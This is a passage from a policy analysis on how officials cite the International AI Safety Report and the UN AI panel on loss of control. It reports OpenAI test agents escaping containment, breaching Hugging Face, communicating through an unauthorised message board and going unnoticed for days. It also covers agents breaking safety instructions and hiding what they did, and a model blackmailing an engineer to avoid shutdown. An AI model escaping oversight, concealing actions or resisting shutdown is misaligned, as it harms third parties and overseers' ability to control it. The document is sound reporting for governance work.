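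An opponent may accept every sentence in the eight pages and still conclude that the government should wait. The Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can lead to useless or harmful rules and waiting can leave society exposed, but it doesn't say which mistake is worse. The official can use it to show that waiting is risky, but not that the government should act now.

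## Checking whether the Report has been overtaken

An accurate quotation from the Report can still mislead an audience, because AI has changed since Bengio and colleagues gathered their evidence. The 2026 edition relies on work published before December 2025, so an official who cites it in December 2026 is describing AI as it was at least a year earlier.

The Report's definition of loss of control is as usable now as it was in February, but its statements about what AI systems can do go out of date much faster. One of these is its most reassuring sentence, that current systems can't cause loss of control.

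### The half-hour coding task

In a list of developments since January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably complete some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour". A year earlier the figure had been under ten minutes. Half an hour still sounds like a small task, so a committee will probably picture a tool that needs constant supervision.

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents software and research tasks and compares the results with the time a human expert would need. The length of task an agent can complete depends heavily on how often it has to succeed. In an October 2025 opinion piece, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that in August 2025 the best systems could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that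 would take a human expert over two hours, up from about 40 minutes in January.

The half-hour figure appeared four months later but is lower, presumably because "reliably" means a success rate well above 50%. An official who cites both figures without explaining this will give the impression that AI got worse.

The newest measurements are METR's results up to the spring of 2026, reproduced in the July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN Scientific Panel. The length of task that agents could complete doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since then. In February, Bengio and colleagues gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, so their description of the trend is becoming outdated, as is the half-hour figure.

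The UN Scientific Panel's executive summary says the length of task that agents can manage doubles every four to seven months. If the half-hour figure was right at the end of November 2025 and task length has grown at that rate since, it is now roughly between an hour and 40 minutes and four hours. On the easier 50% standard, the two hours of August 2025 would have become between 10 and 32 hours. These are extrapolations, and an official shouldn't present them as findings. But someone who tells a committee today that agents can manage half-hour tasks is probably understating the length by a factor of three to eight.

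It is safer to take the number from METR's web page on the day of the briefing and to give the success rate with it. The number is directly relevant to loss of control because the ability to carry out long plans is one of the capabilities an AI system would need to cause it.

### What the Key Updates were meant to fix

Bengio and his lead writers started the Key Updates because they anticipated this problem. In the same opinion piece, they gave the example of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. In January 2025 these were a recent development with uncertain implications, but by October millions of people were using them every day.

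In AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called the update "a bridge" to the next full edition. A month later, in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, he said the aim was to "continually provide decision-makers around the world with timely updates".

The method worked in the autumn of 2025, when the team published two updates about six weeks apart, but the team doesn't seem to have used it since. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a third Key Update or an announcement of a third full edition. Australia's industry department, which republishes the Second Key Update by Bengio and colleagues, still described it as the "second of 2 key updates" when it revised the page in June. Bengio pledged continued support for this kind of reporting at a session of the India summit on 20 February 2026, according to Digital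 Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), but the session summary gives no date for another edition.

The first two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, a third would be due in early 2027, so the silence doesn't mean that the series is over. An official who plans to say "the latest edition" in a speech should check the Report's website the day before.

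The word "update" can also mislead people into citing a Key Update as more recent than the 2026 edition, when both Key Updates are older.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets shared by developers. Both companies had reviewed the 2026 edition of the Report before it was published.

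OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, dates the attack to 11–13 July. According to the entry, OpenAI didn't detect the breach for days, and the FBI became involved. An official shouldn't call this an OECD finding, because an AI system wrote the summary and the site carries a warning that its contents don't represent the OECD's official views.

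According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. The known damage was limited. Scientific American reported that the intruder had reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models, but was still checking whether the breach had affected partner or customer data.

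On 21 September, the UN Scientific Panel published a brief on the breach. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), panel co-chair Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long warned about had all come together that summer in a real system rather than a laboratory: a misaligned goal, enough capability to act on it and a permissive environment.

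The UN Scientific Panel offers two explanations for the incident. Its default explanation is a failure of ordinary cybersecurity. IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) mentions weaknesses in how OpenAI isolated its network, handled credentials and monitored the agents. An expert interviewed by Scientific American agreed that better planning could have limited the breach, though he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup.

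The UN Scientific Panel is more worried by the other explanation, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If this is right, better security will help only until agents understand it well enough to plan around it. Both explanations can be true, since an agent with the wrong goal would do the most damage in a badly secured test. A skeptic who blames poor engineering can therefore cite the brief too, as long as he also mentions the Panel's greater worry about training.

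The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat their uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. An official who quotes the brief needs to include both points, because the headlines were mostly about safeguards "unravelling".

The brief also defines loss of control more broadly than the Report does, as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI was arguably in that situation for several days. It didn't meet the Report's definition, because there was a clear path to regaining control and Hugging Face took it.

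### Which sentences still hold

The sentence most in doubt is "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks". The breach doesn't strictly refute it, since nobody lost control in the Report's sense. But "current" referred to the systems of 2025, and Bengio and colleagues have published no judgement on those of 2026. An official can still quote the sentence if they give its date, because the Report can't support it as a claim about today's AI.

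The statement that AI systems showed "early signs" of the relevant capabilities has aged in the same way, and now probably says too little.

The finding that no system could yet combine the necessary capabilities over long periods in the real world also looks less secure. OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on a real company for about three days without OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face did catch them, and three days may not count as a long period, so the finding still offers some reassurance, though less than it did in February.

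The Report's account of the three conditions has held up well, and the UN Scientific Panel used almost the same list to analyse the breach. However, Bengio and colleagues specified *sufficient* capabilities, including the ability to resist attempts to regain control, and these agents evidently didn't have enough of that ability. The presence of all three conditions therefore doesn't mean that each was present to the degree that loss of control requires. The Report also describes the third condition as an enabling *deployment* environment, but OpenAI was testing these agents and hadn't deployed them to anyone.

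That second point adds to the Report's warning about unreliable tests before release, because in July the test itself did the harm.

Experts still disagree about how likely loss of control is, and they interpret the breach differently. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had been collecting patterns of AI behaviour that would be worrying if observed. It now lists the breach as its first "indication", meaning documented evidence that such a pattern is occurring. LeCun still sees engineering failures. The Report's statements that the severity could be extreme and that managing the risk could require substantial preparation also still hold, because they don't depend on the state of AI in any particular year.

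An official who wants to mention the breach can add it to the Report's finding like this:

The International AI Safety Report, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI did not notice for days. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the main risk factors for loss of control were present together in that incident, but the panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

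British officials can cite a domestic source for the general point. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, says that agents breaking out of test environments have damaged public trust in AI.

### What the UN Scientific Panel is

The UN Scientific Panel has published twice since the Report's evidence cutoff, so an official might reasonably prefer to cite the Panel. Its name also carries more weight with people who have never heard of the Report. But few people know how the Panel works, and they make false assumptions about it because "UN" is in its name.

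The General Assembly created it through resolution 79/325, which member states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* explains how the members got their seats:

1. The UN held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries.
2. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, chosen for expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and gender. Governments could put names forward, but no nationality could have more than two members.
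3. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026.
4. At their inaugural meeting on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs: Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Members serve in a personal capacity. A late draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, gave them three-year terms and let the General Assembly decide in 2027 whether to continue the arrangement.

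Governments chose the panel's members but don't approve its text. The members decide the wording, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. In *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a council of 40 member states that could amend the annual report by a two-thirds majority and would have to approve the final version. Under that design, a minister could have said that governments had accepted the findings, as with an IPCC summary.

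Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes a dispute over government influence in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the experts, but richer countries fervently opposed any channel for such influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution and left the co-chairs, with up to three vice-chairs, to write the rules of procedure.

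The preliminary report's disclaimer describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. It also affirms their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where the drafters presumably meant "unanimous". The disclaimer still claims more agreement than the Report, which doesn't claim any consensus among its contributors.

The resolution also limits the UN Scientific Panel to civilian matters, and the July report leaves out military uses of AI and autonomous weapons. Defence officials therefore can't expect the Panel to help with loss of control of a military system, which is one of the most dangerous cases.

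### What its members say about control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for a meeting of governments in Geneva five days later, according to the report's web page. The *Preliminary Report* covers a much wider range of topics than the Report, including farming, schools, children's rights and the many languages that AI systems handle badly, but it has only a few short passages on loss of control.

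Those passages are blunter than the Report's. The UN Scientific Panel states that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". It says that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act, and that existing oversight can't adequately manage that risk. It also finds growing evidence that agents already violate instructions. The breach at Hugging Face began ten days after publication, so this report too was soon out of date on its most alarming subject.

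An official who quotes these sentences from the July report will have less material to defend them with than one who quotes the Report. The Report has eight pages on the capabilities involved, the experiments and the reasons some experts think loss of control is implausible. The July report's passages are too short to cover much of this. It can also be careless with details. It states that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but cites only a blog post by Google's chief executive.

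UN officials have oversold the document. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations press release that the realities it describes were now "independently verified". But the panel's members synthesise existing research, so they haven't verified anything in the sense most people would understand. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres urging all leaders to act on the evidence "without delay". That appeal was his own, as the members, like the writers of the Report, are not supposed to prescribe policy.

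The September brief calls for further caution because the UN Scientific Panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. It came out two months after the breach, which is fast for an international body, probably partly because the Panel did less checking.

### Whether it has shown its independence

A week after the July report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the report left the most basic question open, because readers couldn't tell how the experts stay independent of industry or governments.

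Some of their complaints are about money. The donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The report lists the donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and it includes no declarations of the members' own interests. Oweke adds that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

Tucker and colleagues also objected to the science. The members are supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, but the critics found that they had played down the disagreement. The report warns against relying on safety tests that developers design themselves, but bases many of its own claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or people close to them. It also focuses on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are research interests of some of its most prominent members, without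 explaining how it chose its priorities.

This last complaint is the most awkward for anyone citing the UN Scientific Panel on loss of control. An opponent can say the subject is prominent because Bengio is co-chair. Tucker and colleagues didn't go that far. They said they had no evidence of capture and no doubts about the members' integrity, but wanted to see the method. They aren't hostile to the panel either, since one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended it.

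The UN Scientific Panel doesn't appear to have answered the article directly, but its FAQ, written before the report came out, partly addresses it. Members have to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, and nobody at the UN signs off on the findings.

This deals fairly well with the fear that governments filter the text. It does little to answer the complaint about industry, because disclosing an interest to the UN doesn't make it public. It also leaves open the position of the secretariat, which the UN's digital technology office coordinates. According to Oweke, member states had been unwilling to give that office the job and had wanted to draw on several UN agencies. The FAQ lists staff from two other agencies, but the digital technology office still leads. On the evidence so far, an official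 can say that the experts write their own text, but not that they have shown they are free of conflicts of interest.

The Report marks company research in its references and gives more space to disagreement, so it would do better on two of Tucker and colleagues' criticisms. It isn't clearly better on interests and funding.

### Choosing between the two

| | The Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
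| Origin | Britain commissioned it, with the support of the governments at Bletchley Park | The General Assembly created it by consensus |
| Who picks the experts | Bengio picks the writers; governments nominate reviewers | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who decides the wording | Bengio and his writers | The 40 members |
| Newest text on loss of control | February 2026, on evidence from before December 2025 | September 2026, in an unedited brief |
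| Detail on loss of control | Eight pages on capabilities, experiments and disagreements | Short passages in July, then a brief built around one incident |
| Next text | None announced | Annual report for a meeting in New York in May 2027 |
| Bengio's role | Chair | Co-chair, with Maria Ressa |

The Report is the better source for a briefing on what loss of control means and why experts disagree about it, because it is more careful and a hostile reader will find fewer imprecise sentences in it. It is no use for anything about the summer of 2026, so the official has to cite the UN brief or the companies' own statements for that.

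A diplomat speaking to governments that had no nominee on the Report's advisory panel would do better to cite the UN Scientific Panel, which the whole General Assembly set up. Pakistan, Ethiopia and Russia, for example, each have a national on the UN panel but had no nominee on the advisory panel for the Report's 2026 edition.

Many officials will want to cite both. That is sensible for the September brief, which covers events that the Report couldn't. But they shouldn't say that two separate international bodies have reached the same conclusion, since any agreement is partly due to the same people having read the same studies. Bengio leads the Report and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, and two other members of the panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 edition. The July report also cites the 2026 edition and borrows its idea of an "evidence dilemma".

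An opponent who knows this can make the official look careless or dishonest just by asking who the chairs are. An official who wants a second source for the breach should cite Hugging Face, which found the agent in its own systems and had no part in writing the UN brief.

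## How officials in Britain and elsewhere have cited the Report since 2025

Officials outside the United States have used the Report in three ways. Some have announced it, usually to show that their government takes AI seriously. Others have used its explanations or findings to describe a risk. A few have argued that the government should do something because of what the Report says.

Most of the examples come from the British Parliament, where mentions of the Report commonly just announce it. In the debates, answers and letters that deal most directly with loss of control, only a House of Lords Library briefing relies on the Report to describe the risk, and only one peer used it to ask for a decision.

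### Ministers announce it

On 29 January 2025, the day the first full edition came out, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, sent a copy to Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) began his covering letter with the government's plans for economic growth and called the Report a future resource for policymakers worldwide. He wrote that people would benefit from AI safely only if someone managed its risks. He didn't say what the risks were or mention loss of control, although the edition he enclosed had a section on it.

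Kyle described the Report's origins carefully, writing that 30 nations had agreed to support it and that Britain had commissioned it as host of the summit. But he called the members of the Expert Advisory Panel "representatives" of their countries, when they were only nominees.

His department's press release of the same day is less accurate. It said that 30 countries had "put forward" the 100 experts, but each country had put forward only its one nominee to the Panel. An official who needs a British government source for the Report's origins would do better to cite Kyle's letter than the press release.

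The press release also quotes Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, who praised the scientists' work and said it gave governments the evidence they needed to shape AI responsibly. She didn't mention loss of control either. France was about to host the next AI summit, so she had an obvious reason to welcome a document written for it.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, similarly used the second full edition as evidence that Britain still mattered in international discussions of AI. He gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, just after returning from the summit in India. According to the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Lord Rook asked him whether Britain was tying itself too closely to the United States. Narayan replied that he and Bengio had launched the Report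 together in India and that its secretariat was in Britain.

Earlier in the same session, Narayan had praised those discussions for moving away from long-term questions and towards harms that people experience now, such as threats to children online. He called the Bletchley Park summit "a very insular, elite conversation" and said that some 250 people had gone to it, compared with 250,000 to the summit in India. Narayan, who wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, was proud of the Report as a British achievement but didn't seem eager to discuss the kind of risk that governments had commissioned it to study. A civil servant who assumes that a minister's praise for the Report extends to its section on loss of control could be wrong.

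Announcements elsewhere follow the same pattern. Australia's industry department credits four contributing Australian organisations, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy, on its web page about the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues. The page gives its publication date as 3 February 2025, a year too early, so the date in any reference copied from it will need correcting. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, welcomed the same edition in his foreword.

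Ministers risk nothing by announcing the Report in this way, because they don't have to repeat any of its findings. Their announcements show that governments consider it respectable, which somewhat helps officials who want to cite it, but they aren't evidence that any minister has relied on it when talking about loss of control.

### The Lords Library describes a risk

The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate of 8 January 2026 is the best example of someone using the Report to explain loss of control. In his question, Lord Fairfax quoted the warning by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5. McCallum had not explained how AI might evade human control, so the Library used the Report to explain it.

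Ten of the 18 footnotes in the briefing's background section cite the January 2025 edition, and no later footnote does. The Library used the Report only to describe the evidence, which is the Report's intended purpose. For British policy and campaigners' proposals, it relied on government papers, Hansard and the organisations themselves.

The briefing's main claims about loss of control compare with the 2025 edition as follows:

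| What the Library wrote | Pages it cites | Comparison with the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 countries at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the Report | 101–107, for the whole sentence | Wrong: Britain commissioned it and the others agreed to support it |
| Loss of control could be passive or active | 101–107 | Accurate |
| Experts agree that AI systems can't currently undermine human control | 103, and page 20 of the First Key Update | Slightly too strong: the edition reports a "broad consensus" that systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control |
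| Some systems have begun to show "rudimentary versions" of the relevant capabilities | 103 | Consistent with the "modest advancement" that the edition describes |
| Experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk | None | Accurate, but it omits how far apart they are, from "implausible" to "likely" |
| Some experts think loss of control could threaten human existence | 108, and a government paper from 2023 | Accurate, but it omits that researchers have described the path to catastrophe only "in broad strokes" |

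The mistake about who commissioned the Report was avoidable. Kyle's letter gives the correct account, and he had told Onwurah that he would place it in the libraries of both Houses.

The claim that experts agree was reasonable in early January, but the 2026 edition, published less than four weeks after the debate, does not mention a consensus. Anyone who reused the briefing in February would have repeated a stronger claim than that edition supports.

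The Library also cited two recent sources, the First Key Update from October and a report that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had published on 18 December, three weeks before the debate. But its source on how quickly the dangerous capabilities might advance was the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, a paper from October 2023 that predates every edition of the Report. That paper is labelled "Not a statement of government policy", so a peer would have been wrong to cite that part of the briefing as the government's position.

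The most important omission is the definition of loss of control. The Library explains passive and active loss of control separately but doesn't say what they have in common, so its readers don't learn how narrowly the Report uses the term. The briefing illustrates misalignment with an experiment in which AI models in a made-up company resorted to blackmail. This is a fair example of misalignment, but someone who hasn't seen the definition could easily mistake it for an example of loss of control.

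Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park did something similar in the debate when he said, "We have already had a glimpse of what losing control looks like." His example was an experiment in which one of Anthropic's systems tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. He may not have got this from the briefing, since the experiment was well known. But nobody lost control of anything in that experiment, as a peer could have pointed out using the Report's definition.

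### Thirteen speakers and no citation

None of the 13 speakers in the debate, including the minister who replied, named the Report, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

At least one speaker had used the briefing. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, thanked the Library for its "very helpful notes" and said they included a definition of artificial general intelligence. The briefing doesn't define that term, but it does define superintelligent AI, which is probably what he had in mind. He then argued that governments couldn't regulate advanced AI until they agreed on definitions. He didn't mention the International AI Safety Report at that point, though it defines its terms.

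Five speakers mentioned MI5. Baroness Harding of Winscombe stressed the authority of her source, saying that very real fears had come from "the head of MI5 no less". Three speakers mentioned the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which Lord Goldsmith described as recent although it was more than two and a half years old. He also quoted the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause.

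In the MI5 warning, McCallum spoke of "potential future risks" from "autonomous" systems. The question on the order paper kept those words, but in his speech Lord Fairfax dropped "potential future" and "autonomous" and quoted McCallum as warning simply of "risks". Two weeks later, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell said McCallum had warned of "autonomous systems that are free of human oversight", in an exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). McCallum had said only that such systems might one day evade human oversight. Each peer made the warning more alarming, even though it was only a few sentences long and easy to look up.

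The minister, Lord Leong, was more restrained. He said MI5's warning was about responsibility and had nothing to do with "panic or science fiction scenarios". He also said that without a shared scientific understanding of AI, governments might underreact to threats or overcorrect and harm innovation. The Report makes nearly the same point when it discusses the evidence dilemma. Lord Leong didn't mention the Report, although its purpose is to provide that shared understanding.

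### Quoting Bengio and not his Report

MPs had debated AI safety a month earlier, on 10 December 2025, in Westminster Hall, where they discuss subjects without voting. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, said that developers might lose control of their systems and that this was not science fiction but "the stated concern of the scientists who build this technology".

To support this, he quoted Bengio as saying that if people build AI systems that are smarter than them, misaligned and in competition with them, "then we're basically cooked" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the 2023 extinction statement. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, added that Hinton and Bengio had called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Neither speaker named the Report, though all three scientists had worked on it.

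In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones twice quoted Bengio's warning that AI systems in experiments had chosen to preserve themselves. He signed the red lines call and has followed AI policy for years, so he probably knew of the Report.

Parliamentarians therefore know who Bengio is and regard him as an authority. When they quote him on losing control, they use his interviews and speeches, which are much more quotable than the Report. Each backbencher in Westminster Hall had three minutes to speak. An accurate account of the Report's findings takes about four sentences, two of them caveats, while "we're basically cooked" takes a second or two. But an opponent can dismiss that remark as one man's opinion. The Report is harder to dismiss that way because skeptics of AI risk helped to write it.

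Campaign groups probably influenced the choice of sources too. Mohamed thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare. Lord Fairfax and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, speaking in the same debate, both thanked ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked it three weeks later. When Baroness Cass spoke on 8 January, she could drop some of her quotations because other peers had already used them. Campaigners have little reason to recommend a report that says experts disagree and makes no policy recommendations. If several speakers worked from the same briefings, they may have left out the Report without each considering it and preferring something else.

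### AISI's report as a rival

On 18 December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which has its own section on loss of control and so gives British speakers an alternative to the Report. AISI's researchers test AI models on skills a model would need to escape control, and compare the results of models released since 2023. One task is a simplified version of self-replication, in which a model has to copy itself to other computers.

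Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, cited AISI's report within weeks. Westminster Brief records that on 26 January 2026 he put a question to the government citing both the MI5 warning and AISI's statement that, in a worst-case scenario, unintended behaviour by AI systems "could lead to catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Three days later he opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and quoted the AISI passage again, at greater length (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He kept the words that limited the claim, which Lord Fairfax had not done when quoting McCallum.

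The minister's reply on 26 January explains much of why he chose that source. She said that he was right to mention AISI's research, "which is advice the Government listen to and take very seriously". She could hardly have said otherwise, because AISI is part of her own department. It is easier for a minister to thank a peer for mentioning an international report and then ignore it than to do the same with a warning from the government's own experts.

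Citing MI5 gives speakers a similar advantage, and MI5's involvement also makes loss of control a question of national security, which people in Westminster treat as serious by default. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets some of the same benefit, since it lists the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the "national security community" among its partners. An official worried about sounding sensational may feel safer citing those names than a list of professors.

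AISI is also blunter about loss of control than the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which has no phrase on the subject as quotable as AISI's "catastrophic, irreversible". But AISI's sentence describes only a worst case and doesn't indicate how likely it is.

A careful opponent can exploit weaknesses in these sources. McCallum offered no evidence, so an official who relies on him can't answer follow-up questions about how AI might evade control. AISI offers plenty of evidence, but it is a government body reporting on a problem that the government says it is managing. That makes it a poor source for persuading foreign diplomats, who may see its findings as a British view, or for arguing that AISI isn't enough. AISI also supplies most of the Report's secretariat, so an official who cites both AISI and the Report shouldn't present them as independent confirmations.

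British ministers also cite AISI to reassure. When a peer cites its warnings, the minister replies that AISI exists, has tested more than 30 models and is funding research. On 29 January Lord Hunt asked for an international agreement, and according to Westminster Brief, the minister mostly listed what AISI was doing.

### A definition that the government didn't give

The government could most easily have cited the Report in its written answers, because civil servants draft them and have time to check sources.

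On 17 December 2025, Narayan answered a question that repeated McCallum's phrase about non-human, autonomous systems. His answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said that the possibility of losing control of advanced AI "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention", but didn't name any of them. The Report would have been an obvious source, although it would have supported "some experts" better than "many", since it doesn't say how many hold each view.

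In February 2026 someone in Parliament asked more specifically how Narayan's department defined AI loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. In his answer of 5 March, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) repeated that many experts took the possibility seriously, described AISI's research, and mentioned funding of up to £27 million for work on alignment. He gave no definition and didn't answer the part about other departments. The answer also no longer included the phrase "warrants close attention", though that may not mean much.

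This gap in the British record is especially strange because, a month earlier, the department had published a definition in the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, for which Narayan himself had written a foreword. He could have quoted it in one line and added that the authors were independent. According to the House of Lords Library, the government had also commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents, and in July 2025 RAND recommended that governments, developers and others establish a clear, shared definition.

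Officials may have avoided quoting a definition in Parliament because they worried that doing so would turn it into government policy, with consequences for future legislation. The Report's disclaimer separates its text from governments' views, and they may have wanted to keep that separation. But an official in another department who needs a definition still doesn't have one from the government. The Report's is the best available substitute, provided the official attributes it to the Report.

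The government had another chance to cite the Report two weeks later, when it answered a peer's question about Britain's role in international AI safety governance and AISI's partnerships. In the answer, given on 19 March, Lloyd (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) listed AISI's agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts and its role coordinating an international network on testing. She didn't mention the Report, although AISI provides its secretariat. The Report didn't come up on 23 June either, when peers spent a whole question session on global AI governance (Westminster Brief, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

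Two web searches found no other written answers that name the Report, but some may exist, because web searches miss a lot of the parliamentary record.

### One attempt to justify a decision

On 3 February 2026, the day the second full edition came out, Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who sits in the Lords without a party, cited it in a request to the government. His question is the clearest example of a British parliamentarian trying to justify a decision with the Report.

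When peers questioned Lord Leong about superintelligence, Lord Tarassenko described the new edition as a scientific assessment "guided by 100 experts from 30 different countries" and chaired by one of the "godfathers of AI" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said a key finding was that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated, and asked whether it was time for AISI and the Alan Turing Institute to convene a commission of experts to investigate what this faster progress could lead to.

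His description is slightly inaccurate, since "30 different countries" repeats a common mistake. It is also vague, because "more quickly than anticipated" leaves out who had anticipated what. The Australian government's summary of the edition is safer, because it says only that capabilities have continued to improve. These are small faults in a question he had to ask within hours of publication, and nobody in the chamber challenged them.

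Nobody challenged the Report, and Lord Leong didn't mention it. He said that the government was taking an "evidence-led approach" and that AISI was testing models for dangerous behaviour, including deception and self-replication. He didn't say yes or no to the commission. Lord Tarassenko's choice of a source that was hard to attack made no visible difference to the answer.

After talking to colleagues at AISI and the Turing Institute, Lord Tarassenko backed Baroness Harding's proposal for a commission in the debate of 29 January, five days before the 2026 edition appeared. The new edition gave him a fresh reason to ask again, which is a good use of it. But the Report wasn't why he wanted a commission, so an official shouldn't cite this exchange as a case of the Report leading to a policy proposal. The finding he chose was also about the speed of progress, not loss of control.

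Unsurprisingly, people rarely cite a policy-neutral document when they ask for decisions. They seem to prefer evidence about a specific recent event.

In the debate of 16 June 2026, for example, peers discussed Mythos and Fable, two models from Anthropic (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). One peer said that AISI had found ways around the models' safeguards before the launch and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The peer therefore asked for AISI to have legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. The minister didn't agree, but she had to respond to a claim about a particular product. Lord Tarassenko, who also spoke that day, now wanted the government to pay for a British AI model. He cited a group within the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister, and didn't mention the Report again.

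Onwurah, to whom Kyle had sent the first full edition, wrote to Narayan that September on behalf of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough and whether developers had to report serious incidents. She based her questions on the July breach at Hugging Face, and noted that OpenAI's agents had got past their test limits by communicating through an unauthorised message board. She didn't cite the Report, which was too old to add much to these questions.

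The Report could still have helped a minister answer her. The minister would need to explain whether the breach was a loss of control, a failure of ordinary security or both, and the Report provides the terms for that, while a news story or a test result does not. British speakers have mostly used other sources to get attention, which is probably sensible, but they have then lacked a source that explains what loss of control means.

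### The EU, other countries and risk planners

The European Union has addressed loss of control by a different route, its code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), the code covers four kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

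Loss of control is on the EU code's list of risks that AI companies should deal with. For an official in Brussels, that may be a better defence against the charge of science fiction than any scientific assessment. But the list doesn't show that the EU relied on the Report, and the code defines loss of control more broadly than the Report does. An official can cite the code to show that the subject is legitimate and the Report to explain the evidence, as long as the briefing doesn't suggest that one is the source of the other.

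The British record doesn't show how officials in Canada, Singapore or China have used the Report, or how Indian officials have used it beyond Vaishnaw's foreword. Britain is also unusual because it commissioned the Report and has its own well-funded institute to quote. The Report could be more useful to officials in countries without such an institute, who have fewer domestic sources to cite.

Citations in government risk planning would be more significant than any of the speeches, because planners have to decide which risks deserve money and staff. Britain has several such planning documents. The Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers long-lasting problems and accompanies the National Risk Register, which deals with sudden emergencies. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* updates a set of scenarios that the office says departments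 have used widely. An official who wants to claim that British planners rely on the Report for loss of control should first check the references in these documents, since they could discuss AI without relying on the Report, even though the same government paid for it.

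## Citing the Report where the government has declined to back it: the United States

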